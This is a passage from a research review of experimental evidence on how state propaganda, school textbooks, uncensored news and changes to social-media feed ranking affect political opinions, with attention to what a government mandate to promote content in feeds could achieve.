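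Huang found a clearer backlash with cruder material. In the 2016 experiment, 598 participants read either nothing or one of three state media items. One was a poem idolising Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan pledging loyalty to the Party. Another was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly questioned Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The third was a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with the state broadcaster's New Year gala, which people in China had widely ridiculed.

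Huang added up answers to five questions, each scored from 0 to 1, on subjects such as the state of the country and the government's responsiveness. Across the three pieces of content, the total fell by 0.19, about 4% of its range. The poem lowered it most, by 0.31, while the gala report had no clear effect. Even participants who already favoured a strong government did not come away with a better opinion. The backlash was fairly modest, and part of it concerned the country rather than its rulers. The clearest change on a single question was greater interest in moving abroad, whereas the drop in the government's rating could have been due to chance.

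An experiment with 895 Chinese internet users in the summer of 2018 is a partial exception to the general pattern. It used four items from official media, including a polished video about China's progress and an article about the worldwide popularity of Xi's book. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds and earlier attitudes, the items raised support for the regime by 3.9 percentage points. Without adjustment, only the article about the book had a clear effect. The items raised participants' estimates of the average person's support by 9.2 points, so participants evidently thought that propaganda worked better on others than it had on them.

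Policy views probably move more easily because people know less about policies. Someone who has never thought about the ownership of steel companies knows little that would contradict a persuasive news report. The same person has dealt with officials, schools and hospitals for decades, and one more minute of praise adds almost nothing to that experience. Few of these experiments asked about values. The closest measure was a preference for state control over markets, which did shift, but testing whether propaganda instils mainstream values would require asking about much more than one industrial policy.

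### Willingness to protest

In Huang's experiment, willingness to join a "collective walk", a common code word for a protest, fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gala report reduced it nearly as much as the other two items did, although the report had not clearly changed opinions of the regime. This fits the theory that hard propaganda works as a signal of power.

Yang and Zhu got a similar result in only one condition. They asked participants whether they would join a protest against a seven-day local lockdown. People who had read hard slogans for zero-COVID followed by hard slogans for reopening were less willing, by 0.23 points out of 7. Yang and Zhu suggest that a government may look more dominant when it can reverse itself so completely. Hard slogans for reopening alone had no clear effect on willingness to protest, and soft messages did not reduce it. The hard reopening slogans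 did make participants more likely to think that the state would regard such a protest as rightful, by 0.24 points, presumably because a local lockdown now went against central government policy. Hard slogans can therefore give people grounds to resist local officials.

The four items in the 2018 experiment left participants' own willingness to protest unchanged on average, but participants thought that other people had become less willing. In a statistical breakdown of the effect, this belief indirectly lowered participants' own willingness, while other influences offset it. This indirect effect is plausible because few people want to protest alone. But the breakdown is valid only if nothing else linked the two answers, and participants stated their own willingness before they guessed other people's.

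All these protest results are answers to hypothetical questions. The draft-law experiment is stronger in this respect because it recorded what people actually wrote. Pressure from fellow citizens is more likely to explain the drop in criticism than a display of state power, because Fisman and colleagues had edited out the publishers of the nationalist clips. Such pressure could also discourage dissent in personalised feeds, where a hidden boost cannot signal state power but a run of indignant videos can still suggest that the whole country feels the same way.

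### From a survey to a feed

#### Forced viewing

Participants in an experiment watch what the researchers give them. Fisman and colleagues also excluded people who finished too quickly, so their estimates apply to fairly attentive viewers who answered questions about the clip soon after watching it. Douyin users can skip a video after two seconds, and the next one may be on an unrelated subject.

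Suppose promotion shows the emotional nationalist clip to 100 users who would otherwise have missed it, and 20 of them watch to the end. If it affects those 20 as it affected the participants, opposing comments will fall by 1.4 per hundred users instead of 7.1. The true figure could be lower, because people who choose to finish a nationalist video probably liked such videos already, and few of them may have intended to criticise the law in the first place. It could also be higher, because people may pay closer attention to a video they chose.

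Researchers could settle this by asking everyone which videos they would like to watch, then assigning videos at random regardless of their answers. They could estimate the effect separately for people who would have chosen the nationalist clip and people who would have skipped it. The most important group for judging the effect of promotion is in between, made up of people who would watch the clip if it appeared at the top of the feed but would never look for it.

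#### Sources, samples and guesswork

The evidence suggests that hiding a clip's source does little to make it more persuasive than it would be on a real platform, where the account name is visible. Among participants who recognised the segments that Pan and colleagues showed as CCTV news, the effects on policy views were at least as large as in the full sample. Shen and Huang assigned the *People's Daily* label at random and found that it made no clear difference, though a label may add little when the text already sounds like *People's Daily*.

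The samples come from online survey companies and crowd-work sites. They are younger, better educated and more urban than China as a whole, and about four-fifths of Shen and Huang's participants had been to college. This matters less for studying feeds than for studying national opinion, since people who are never online don't have a feed. But the results are weaker evidence about older and rural users.

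Participants may also guess what a researcher hopes to hear and answer accordingly. This does not easily explain why the calm nationalist clip had so little effect, since it argued for the same side as the emotional one. In the foreign-aid experiment, about half of the participants wrote a substantive comment, and 22% of those comments opposed aid at least conditionally, so some people were willing to disagree with the official line. Others may have hidden their objections, and Shen and Huang did not use a list experiment, which might have revealed them.

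#### Prior exposure

Everyone in these experiments had seen propaganda before, and by September 2023 participants in the comparison group had probably seen videos about the draft law in their own feeds. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more clip, which may be much smaller than the effect of all the earlier ones. Suppose a campaign has already raised support for a law from 50% to 60%, and one more video would raise it to 61%. Researchers who show that video to a random half of their participants will measure its one-point effect but not the ten-point effect of the earlier campaign.

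Shen and Huang offer saturation as an explanation for their small effects. In the June analysis, the messages had the largest effect, about 0.2 s.d., on people who said they never saw news about foreign aid, and a smaller effect on people who saw it often. This pattern is consistent with saturation, but the evidence is weak. About 97% of participants reported seeing such news at least occasionally, so the estimate for those who never did rests on very few people. Those few may also differ in other ways, such as being less interested in politics and having weaker opinions to begin with.

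Prior exposure can also be used to explain away any finding of no effect. Shen and Huang cite a review by Shen and Yin of 48 experiments on propaganda in China, more than half of which found no statistically clear effect. The participants may have already absorbed the message, or the message may never have persuaded anybody. One more exposure would have no effect in either case, so these experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

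Some of the experiments found that effects fade quickly, which complicates the saturation argument. If the effect of a news segment can disappear within two days, the effects of earlier exposure should fade too, leaving room for a new clip to have an effect. That would fit the draft-law experiment, where an emotional clip had a large effect during an intense campaign. If so, a feed could keep renewing a temporary effect for as long as users kept watching, without needing to build up belief over years.

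## Long exposure to state-backed media, textbooks and the open internet

Most of the experiments above showed people one or two items and questioned them soon afterwards, but someone who uses Douyin every day may see approved videos for years. Researchers can't assign people at random to years of propaganda, so they look for policies that happened to give similar people different exposure, or they pay people to read a source for several weeks. The studies below examine school textbooks, compulsory broadcasts, a newspaper and uncensored internet access. In each, the result depended heavily on whether people could stop using the source, what else they could read and what they already thought.

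### Three years of politics lessons

Between 2004 and 2010, almost every Chinese province adopted new high-school politics textbooks, which the government hoped would give students "a correct worldview". The books linked the government's authority to the rule of law, distinguished "orderly" from "disorderly" political participation, and warned that markets left alone cause waste and inequality. The word "election" appeared 120 times, compared with twice in the old books.

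Provinces switched in different years. In each province, students who entered high school the year before the switch used the old books until they graduated, while those who entered a year later used the new ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this accident of timing to estimate the new books' effects. In spring 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who had left school about one to four years earlier.

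The researchers compared the change between year groups in provinces that switched to the new textbooks with the change between the same year groups elsewhere. Suppose average trust in officials rose from 3.2 to 3.4 where the books changed, and from 3.2 to 3.3 where they did not. The new books would account for a rise of 0.1, because the other 0.1 happened without them. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of any national event that affected a whole year group. Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, but adjusting for income did not alter the results.

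The new textbooks shifted views on government, political institutions and the economy by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits, and less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and other people did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general.

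The reform changed opinions about how China is governed, but other parts of the programme failed. The books had no clear effect on national identity, the patriotic part of "mainstream values", or on attitudes to ethnic minorities. Support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it moved at all, and students did not clearly become more politically active.

Students may have been repeating what they had learned to say, although their answers don't look like recitation. Cantoni and colleagues avoided questions that resembled exam questions. The most common rating for trust in local government was 3 out of 5 under both sets of textbooks, and more students gave the police a 2 than a 5. But students could still have learned which opinions were safe without giving the top score.

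Students who had used the new books also knew more about China's village elections, and that knowledge alone may explain part of why they rated the country as more democratic. Because the old books were official too, the study measures the effect of revising political education, which could be much smaller than the effect of political education as a whole.

The textbook shifts were smaller than some that Pan and colleagues found immediately after a single television segment, but they were still present years later, whereas most of the television effects had faded within two days. But students had studied the textbook material for a high-stakes university entrance exam, which no platform can require of its users. Peking University students are unusually good at absorbing textbooks and have a reputation for being liberal, so the effect on other students could be smaller or larger. Only 18.6%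 of those invited answered the survey. When the researchers later questioned 347 students who had not responded, the effects were in the same direction for eight of twelve groups of questions.

### Audiences that can leave

Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's president until 2013, could interrupt every broadcast channel with a live government programme, known as a *cadena* or "chain". His government aired 1,731 of them between 1999 and June 2008, some lasting more than four hours. It did not announce them in advance, so viewers had chosen a channel before they knew a *cadena* was coming. In *The Limits of Propaganda*, Knight and Tribin (2017) used television ratings from 2006 and 2007 to see who stopped watching.

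When a cadena interrupted the news, opposition channels typically lost about 29% of their audience, moderate channels held steady, and the state channel gained about 22%. All of them were showing the same programme, but their audiences differed, since about half of opposition voters relied mainly on an opposition channel for news and only 2% on the state channel.

Viewers' reactions also depended on the subject. The gap between private and state channels was widest for programmes about the public services Chávez was providing, often to his core voters, and narrowest for general reports on the country's progress.

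Politics may not explain the whole gap between private and state channels, because their ratings also diverged when ordinary entertainment followed the news. But in those cases the ratings of opposition and moderate channels changed in much the same way, whereas opposition channels lost far more viewers than moderate ones when a cadena aired.

Venezuelan cable channels did not have to carry cadenas, the president's programmes that filled the broadcast channels. People without cable could only watch the president or switch off. RCTV, the country's largest opposition channel, lost its broadcast licence in May 2007 and reopened on cable that July. During cadenas, its cable ratings rose by 69%, and the ratings of its news programmes rose by 171%.

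A 29% loss still leaves about 71% of the opposition audience, though the ratings don't show how many were listening. A promoted video is easier to leave than a cadena, so it should lose more of the sceptics. But a video lasts only a minute, and some people who would never sit through a speech may let it play.

The ratings don't measure opinions, so Knight and Tribin used persuasion rates from other studies to estimate how much influence the government lost.

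Studies of RCTV's closure do measure its effect on votes. Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, found that support for Chávez fell afterwards in places that could still receive Globovision, another opposition channel, compared with places that could not. Kronick and Marshall (2024), in *Collateral Censorship*, looked at voters without cable, who had lost RCTV altogether. Chávez gained some support because these voters saw less news critical of him, but he lost more because they punished him for taking away a popular channel. About three-quarters of RCTV's programming had been entertainment.

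Closing the Venezuelan channel was censorship, but promotion also takes away things people would have enjoyed, because each promoted video fills a slot that another would have had. Douyin users never see the displaced video, so they have less reason to be angry than Venezuelans, who knew which channel had gone and who had closed it.

#### Channel numbers as an accidental ranking

American cable television comes closer to a test of ranking. The same news channel has different numbers in different places, which can affect how often people come across it. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used these differences to study how watching slanted news affects voting. If cable companies chose the numbers for reasons unrelated to local politics, a link between a channel's number and local votes must come from what people watched. The comparison would fail if companies gave a conservative channel a better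 number in conservative towns.

Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, cites this work among the evidence that slanted media can change political preferences. The work's design is especially relevant to promotion because a better channel number makes a programme easier to find without altering it or removing its rivals. But a channel keeps its number for a long time and viewers can learn it, while a post may hold the top slot in a feed for a few seconds.

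### A rival source within reach

Chinese censorship blocks many foreign news sites, but software to bypass the blocks was cheap and widely available in 2015. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave some students at two Beijing universities a free 18-month subscription to such software. Of the roughly 1,800 students they recruited, they set aside 331 who already used similar tools and randomly assigned the rest to receive the software or not.

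Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received just the software activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated the account. Fewer than 5% of the software's regular users often visited foreign news sites.

Another group received the software and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, newsletters described blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from domestic reports. The students still did not read the sites. They were then offered four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that they could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the software began spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

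The encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, they spent an average of 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than students with access alone, counting those who never activated the software as spending zero minutes. They read more when the news was sensitive. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), they spent about nine minutes reading around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, compared with two for students with access alone. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

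The encouraged students' opinions changed a great deal considering how little they read. By April 2017, they rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower than other students did, on a scale from 0 to 10, and expected China's economy to grow 0.9 percentage points more slowly. The share planning to apply to graduate school abroad was 21.1% among the other students and 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students. The encouraged students were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

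Chen and Yang also sent the newsletters and quizzes to students who had no access to the sites. These students' views hardly differed from those of students who received nothing, which suggests that the effects came from reading foreign news rather than from the researchers' apparent approval of it. A list experiment at the start of the study, which concealed individual answers, found little sign that students were hiding distrust of the central government. It estimated that 69.7% did not completely trust the government, compared with 68.9% when students were asked directly.

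The new opinions were not always more accurate. Encouraged students became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their forecasts of American growth moved further from the true figure. Their outlook had shifted toward that of the source they were reading, as might happen to viewers of state media.

The encouraged students were still reading the site up to the final survey, so the study measures the effect of continuing exposure. It doesn't show that a few months of exposure has a permanent effect. If the students had lost access a year earlier, their trust in the government might have recovered.

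The most useful finding for promotion is that making content available is not enough to get people to look at it. Newsletters that told students where to find the news had no effect, while the quizzes got them to open it. A feed is more direct than a newsletter because it plays the video without waiting for the user to look for it, but it doesn't pay the user to watch. Students who tried the *New York Times* also came to value foreign news more highly. Most Chinese users have known state media all their lives, so another month of exposure is less likely to raise their opinion of it.

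### Prior opinion and backlash

Kao ran a similar experiment with media friendly to Beijing during Taiwan's 2020 presidential election. A Taiwanese billionaire with large businesses in mainland China had owned the China Times group since 2008, and the group's coverage favoured Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred. Kao set up a website that carried the group's political news, unaltered and labelled with its source. For the two weeks before the vote, half the participants could visit this site, 20% could visit a matching site with the group's entertainment news, and 30% could visit neither. Participants received daily reminders and about $5 if they averaged three minutes a day. Kao excluded the media group's regular readers from the experiment.

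The political site raised the share of participants who moved to Han by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 6.0 to 18.3). It also improved attitudes toward the People's Republic by 0.21 standard deviations. Participants became more favourable to trade with China and less inclined to see it as a threat, but they did not think better of Xi Jinping's leadership in world affairs. The entertainment site carried the same source label but had no such effects, so the political content must have mattered.

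The 12.2-point figure is closer to an effect on readers than to an effect on everyone offered the political site. Of the 2,077 people who started the study, only 949 completed the survey after the election. About half of those offered the site visited it, and 88.5% of these visitors finished the study, so visitors must have made up nearly all of that group's final respondents. If the people who dropped out were unaffected, the average effect across everyone offered the site would be less than half as large. Kao made that assumption as a check and still found a clear positive effect.

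Kao also estimates that Han would have received 1.7 percentage points less of the vote without the China Times website. This estimate is much weaker because it counts each visit as a different person, relies on web traffic from five years later, and assumes that people who followed a single link responded like participants who read the news for two weeks.

#### Who moved, and in which direction

The effects came from voters with no party and those already friendly to Beijing. Voters sceptical of Beijing did not shift toward Han at all, and the results suggest that they came to like both him and the People's Republic less. They had read the site about as much as the others, so avoidance can't explain the difference. Opponents in Venezuela left, but Kao gave opponents a reason to stay, and they seem to have argued back.

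Circumstances favoured persuasion, because Han was an unconventional candidate and 39.6% of participants were undecided a month before the election. Those who followed the election least were the easiest to persuade. Kao surveyed people the day after the vote, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

Backlash also appears in research on radio. DellaVigna and colleagues (2014) linked Croats' exposure to Serbian radio with more anti-Serbian feeling and behaviour. Adena and colleagues (2015) found that propaganda helped mobilise support for the regime in Nazi Germany, though in Knight and Tribin's summary of that work, a predisposition against the message could limit its effect. A national average can therefore hide opposite shifts. If a broadcast raises support by four points among the 70% who are open to it and lowers it by six among the other 30%, the average rises by only one point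 while the two groups end up ten points further apart.

In Beijing, by contrast, the students who had thought best of the government changed most when they read foreign news. They may have been hearing the criticisms for the first time, whereas Taiwan's sceptics had heard Beijing's case for years and had answers ready. If so, opponents resist a message most when they know it well. This would apply to approved content in China, where even the sceptics grew up with it.

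Foreign media do not always weaken a government. Chen and Yang cite a study by Kern and Hainmueller (2009), which found that East Germans who could watch West German television became more supportive of the East German regime.

#### Comparing the sizes

Researchers often compare such studies by their persuasion rate, which is the share of people not already holding a view who adopted it because of the exposure. The median across many questions was 8% for the Chinese textbooks and 44.8% for the uncensored internet in Chen and Yang's 2018 draft. Kao reports 15.9% for the China Times and cites 40.1% for Chen and Yang's experiment.

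Critical news may persuade better than official lessons, roughly as the theory of rational discounting would predict, but the several-fold difference between their persuasion rates means little. The rates depend on how researchers define exposure and whom they count as open to persuasion. For example, Kao gives 11.6% for a well-known study of Fox News, while Cantoni and colleagues give 3 to 8% for the same study. The textbook figure also covers everyone who used the books, while the figure for the uncensored internet covers only students who actively used the software.

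### From classrooms and television to feeds

| Setting | Could people avoid the content? | Could they see the source? | Were rival media available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics textbooks | Hardly, because of the exam | Yes | Some, within a censored internet |
| Venezuelan cadenas | Yes, most easily with cable | Yes | Yes |
| *New York Times* in Beijing | Yes, but quizzes paid them to look | Yes | Yes, mainly domestic media |
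| China Times in Taiwan | Yes, but Kao paid them to read | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese feed under a mandate | Yes, by swiping | The account, but not the promotion | Few that criticise the government |

Of these cases, the Venezuelan one is most like a feed in how easily people can avoid content. The large effects come from settings where an exam or a payment held people's attention, so they show what promoted content might do to users who watch it regularly. How far they apply to a mandate depends on how many users become regular viewers because of the promotion. The experience of Beijing students with free access suggests that this number could be very small when people have to look for the content, though it may be larger when a feed shows it to them.

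None of these studies tested hidden promotion. Students knew who wrote their textbooks, and every article on Kao's site carried the China Times name. Kao argues that a local outlet under Beijing's influence may persuade better than an openly Chinese one, but did not compare the two. As in the experiments in China, a visible source with a known slant could still influence people, though hiding the source might reduce the backlash by giving sceptics less to react against.

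Rival media weaken the effect of state messages but do not eliminate it. Taiwanese voters had a free press and still responded to two weeks of one-sided news. In Beijing, reading foreign reporting for a few minutes a week reduced the support for the government that years of domestic media had presumably built up in students, which suggests that this support depended partly on their not having read such reporting. China combines promotion with censorship, so popular support for official positions cannot be attributed to promotion alone. If a government ordered platforms to promote the same videos but let critics reply, the videos might have much less effect.

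## Experiments that change the ranking itself

Researchers can also change what software shows people first, often without telling them how. These experiments come closest to testing how a mandate would work, because they can trace the effect of a ranking change through to people's beliefs. Most took place in the United States. Experiments in people's real feeds have found either no detectable change in political attitudes or small changes, mostly between 0.03 and 0.12 standard deviations.

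### The order of search results

In 2015 Epstein and Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. They ran five randomized experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, one of them during India's 2014 general election, according to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections*. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift of 39.0% in a replication that was part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

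These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein and Li's *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) gives the counts behind a similar measure. Its three experiments tested the opinions of 1,137 Americans on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the subject could take part. They could spend up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results over five pages. In the AI experiment, one group saw results ordered from the most favourable page to the most critical, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

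Before searching, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups chose the side that their search results would favour. Afterwards, 155 did, an increase of 31. Epstein and Li call this a shift of 25.0% because they divide by the original 124, but it is only 12.6 percentage points of the whole group. On an 11-point scale, each biased group ended up about 0.3 standard deviations from the control group, which is still a large effect for 15 minutes of reading.

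Noticing the bias did not necessarily protect people. In the AI experiment, 38.2% of people in the biased groups noticed it. In one of the 2015 experiments, which disguised the bias better, the 8.6% who spotted it shifted further than everyone else. They may have read more carefully.

A biased ranking places one side's results higher and also lets that side fill the first page, which few people look beyond. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects. They gave people with mild opinions ten results on a debated question, such as whether zoos should exist. Each set was balanced between the two sides, and only the order varied. Most participants changed their attitudes after reading, but the order made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people had moved toward whichever side supplied most of the results they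 examined.

If that is right, a boost matters when it causes users to see an approved video or keeps them from seeing a rival one. Reordering ten videos that a user would watch anyway should have little effect. The finding also fits selection neglect, since participants seem not to have accounted for the results they had not opened.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Over three months, their political knowledge,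 polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

Another experiment in the same collaboration cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, according to a Niskanen Center interview, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. A third experiment reduced reshared posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the Meta experiments that found no effect on political attitudes.

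Critics later pointed out that Facebook's ordinary feed had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Users who kept the ordinary feed were the comparison group, so these changes altered the baseline for measuring the chronological feed's effects.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that gap, but they can't say exactly how much because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.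 Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the changes, while the independent observer of Guess and colleagues' study said the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. The chronological group saw a different mix of posts for three months without a detectable change of opinion. But if the ordinary algorithm polarises people more than the emergency version does, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit of switching away from the ordinary one.

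The episode is also evidence about the first two steps between a mandate and a change in opinion. Meta changed its ranking, which probably shifted exposure across a whole country by about a quarter. Preregistering the experiment did not protect it from this change, because platforms do not announce such changes in advance.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both introducing a ranking algorithm and removing it, whereas the Meta study only removed one from people who already had it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, which included posts from accounts they did not follow, and a chronological feed. Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers, who worked independently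 of X, randomly assigned all participants to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it and surveyed 4,965 of them about seven weeks later.

This let them test the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 users who had started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | +5.2 points | (−1.6) |
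| Share Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | (+0.9) |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | (−1.0) |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | (−0.8) |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 points | (+0.2) |
| Follow a political activist | (+2.3) | (−0.7) |

The figures in parentheses could be due to chance. With this many questions, chance could also produce one or two apparent effects, so the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to where about 45% of it is more conservative.

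Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, with a rough interval of −0.03 to 0.06. This interval excludes a reversal close to 0.12, so a small sample can't explain the lack of an effect.

Neither switch significantly changed party identification or affective polarisation, the difference between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one. Similarly, the propaganda experiments in China changed opinions on particular policies more easily than views of the government.

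The shift in opinion followed a fairly modest change in the feed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological feeds for several hundred participants. Per hundred posts, the ranked feed had about three more conservative posts and one more liberal post than the chronological feed. It also had about six more posts from political activists and nine more from entertainment accounts, but 15.5 fewer from news organisations. Because these changes happened together, the experiment can't show whether the extra conservative posts or the drop in news posts had more influence.

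The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small for a reliable comparison. This resembles Kao's result in Taiwan, where a slanted source persuaded people who were already open to its message.

#### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Users who received the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those activists would then still appear in the chronological feed after the user switched the algorithm off.

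To test this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who stayed on the chronological one. No such difference existed beforehand. People who started on the algorithmic feed had presumably begun following such accounts earlier. Those who switched to the chronological feed kept following them, and the share of conservative posts they saw did not change significantly.

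The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim about persistence comes from comparing two different sets of users. It also rests on a smaller sample, because only 556 people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Among them, the share following any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. That 3.7-point increase is smaller than the 7.4-point change in views of Zelensky, so people who started following conservative accounts can't account for the whole shift in opinion unless those who already followed such accounts added more.

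People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. They were slightly older, more often had a college degree and were more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast, but the adjustment could not account for traits the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control. Alternatively, opinions may persist after people leave the feed that produced them. Someone who came to distrust Zelensky over years on the ranked feed has no particular reason to trust him again after seven weeks without it.

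#### Compliance and attrition

About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The extension recorded a similar rate, 89%, among those who installed it. The 0.12 effect is an intention-to-treat estimate, so participants who didn't keep to their assigned feed probably lowered it slightly.

Attrition, or participants dropping out, could bias the result in either direction. If liberals disliked the ranked feed and left the study while conservatives stayed, the remaining group would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. The dropout rate was 22.7% among people told to switch feeds and 20.9% among those told to keep theirs. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who the extra dropouts were, and concluded that attrition did not explain the results.

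The main uncertainty is the size of the effect, since an interval from 0.04 to 0.21 includes both a trivial shift and a substantial one. The study also covered only active users of one platform during one summer.

Another reason for caution in applying the result to a mandate is that a mandate may promote videos people would rather skip, whereas X's algorithm may have favoured conservative activists because users engaged with them. Posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and people used X more when they had the ranked feed.

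### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the position of hostile political posts and left the rest of the feed alone. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. During the 2024 American election campaign, participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

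The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of some participants and inserted extra ones into the feeds of others. The inserted posts matched the participant's politics and came from other participants' feeds. The first experiment had 727 participants and the second had 529, and each experiment had its own control group.

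Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the experiment that showed people fewer hostile posts, they rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and in the one that showed them more, they rated it 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals barely exclude zero, but two experiments that moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, are more convincing than one.

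In the first experiment, the extension pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day. In the second it added only 11, yet the effect was about as large. The estimates are too imprecise to show that adding a post has more influence than pushing one down, but they suggest that a ranking system can have some effect without filling a feed with a message.

Unlike the studies of textbooks and newspapers, the experiment also provides evidence on hidden changes. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and most of the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Participants are therefore unlikely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

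It is not clear how long the effect lasted. While people were scrolling, seeing fewer hostile posts made them about five points less angry on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about five points angrier. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the final survey. The change in feelings toward the other party was still there, but that survey took place only a day after the experiment ended.

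#### Why only one of the X experiments changed polarisation

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in polarisation after seven weeks, although Piccardi and colleagues found one after seven days. Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference. Piccardi and colleagues' two-degree change is roughly 0.1 standard deviations if thermometer ratings vary about as much as the animosity scores in the five-minute feed experiment, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for partisanship and polarisation combined was almost exactly zero, and a rough interval excludes effects larger than about 0.04 in either direction.

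Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, which changed the whole feed, with more activists and entertainment and less news, and some of these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues also ran their experiment during an election campaign and recruited people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. Gauthier and colleagues combined polarisation with party identification, which rarely changes within a few weeks.

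A change in ranking may affect only people's attitudes toward the subjects of the promoted or demoted posts. For example, a platform that promotes videos of soldiers rescuing flood victims might improve people's opinion of the army without increasing their support for the Party's economic policy.

### Feeds that promote chosen values

Language models can now score posts for almost any quality, including the values the posts express. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. A platform could presumably use the same technique to promote patriotic posts, with the government choosing the value instead of the user.

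The largest test of such rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed new ways to rank posts. Stray and colleagues tested three of the proposals and two rankings of their own for about six months around the 2024 election, on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. One ranking placed constructive posts higher, and another also placed toxic ones lower. A third added posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both sides, and a fifth added news from credible outlets.

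On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly.

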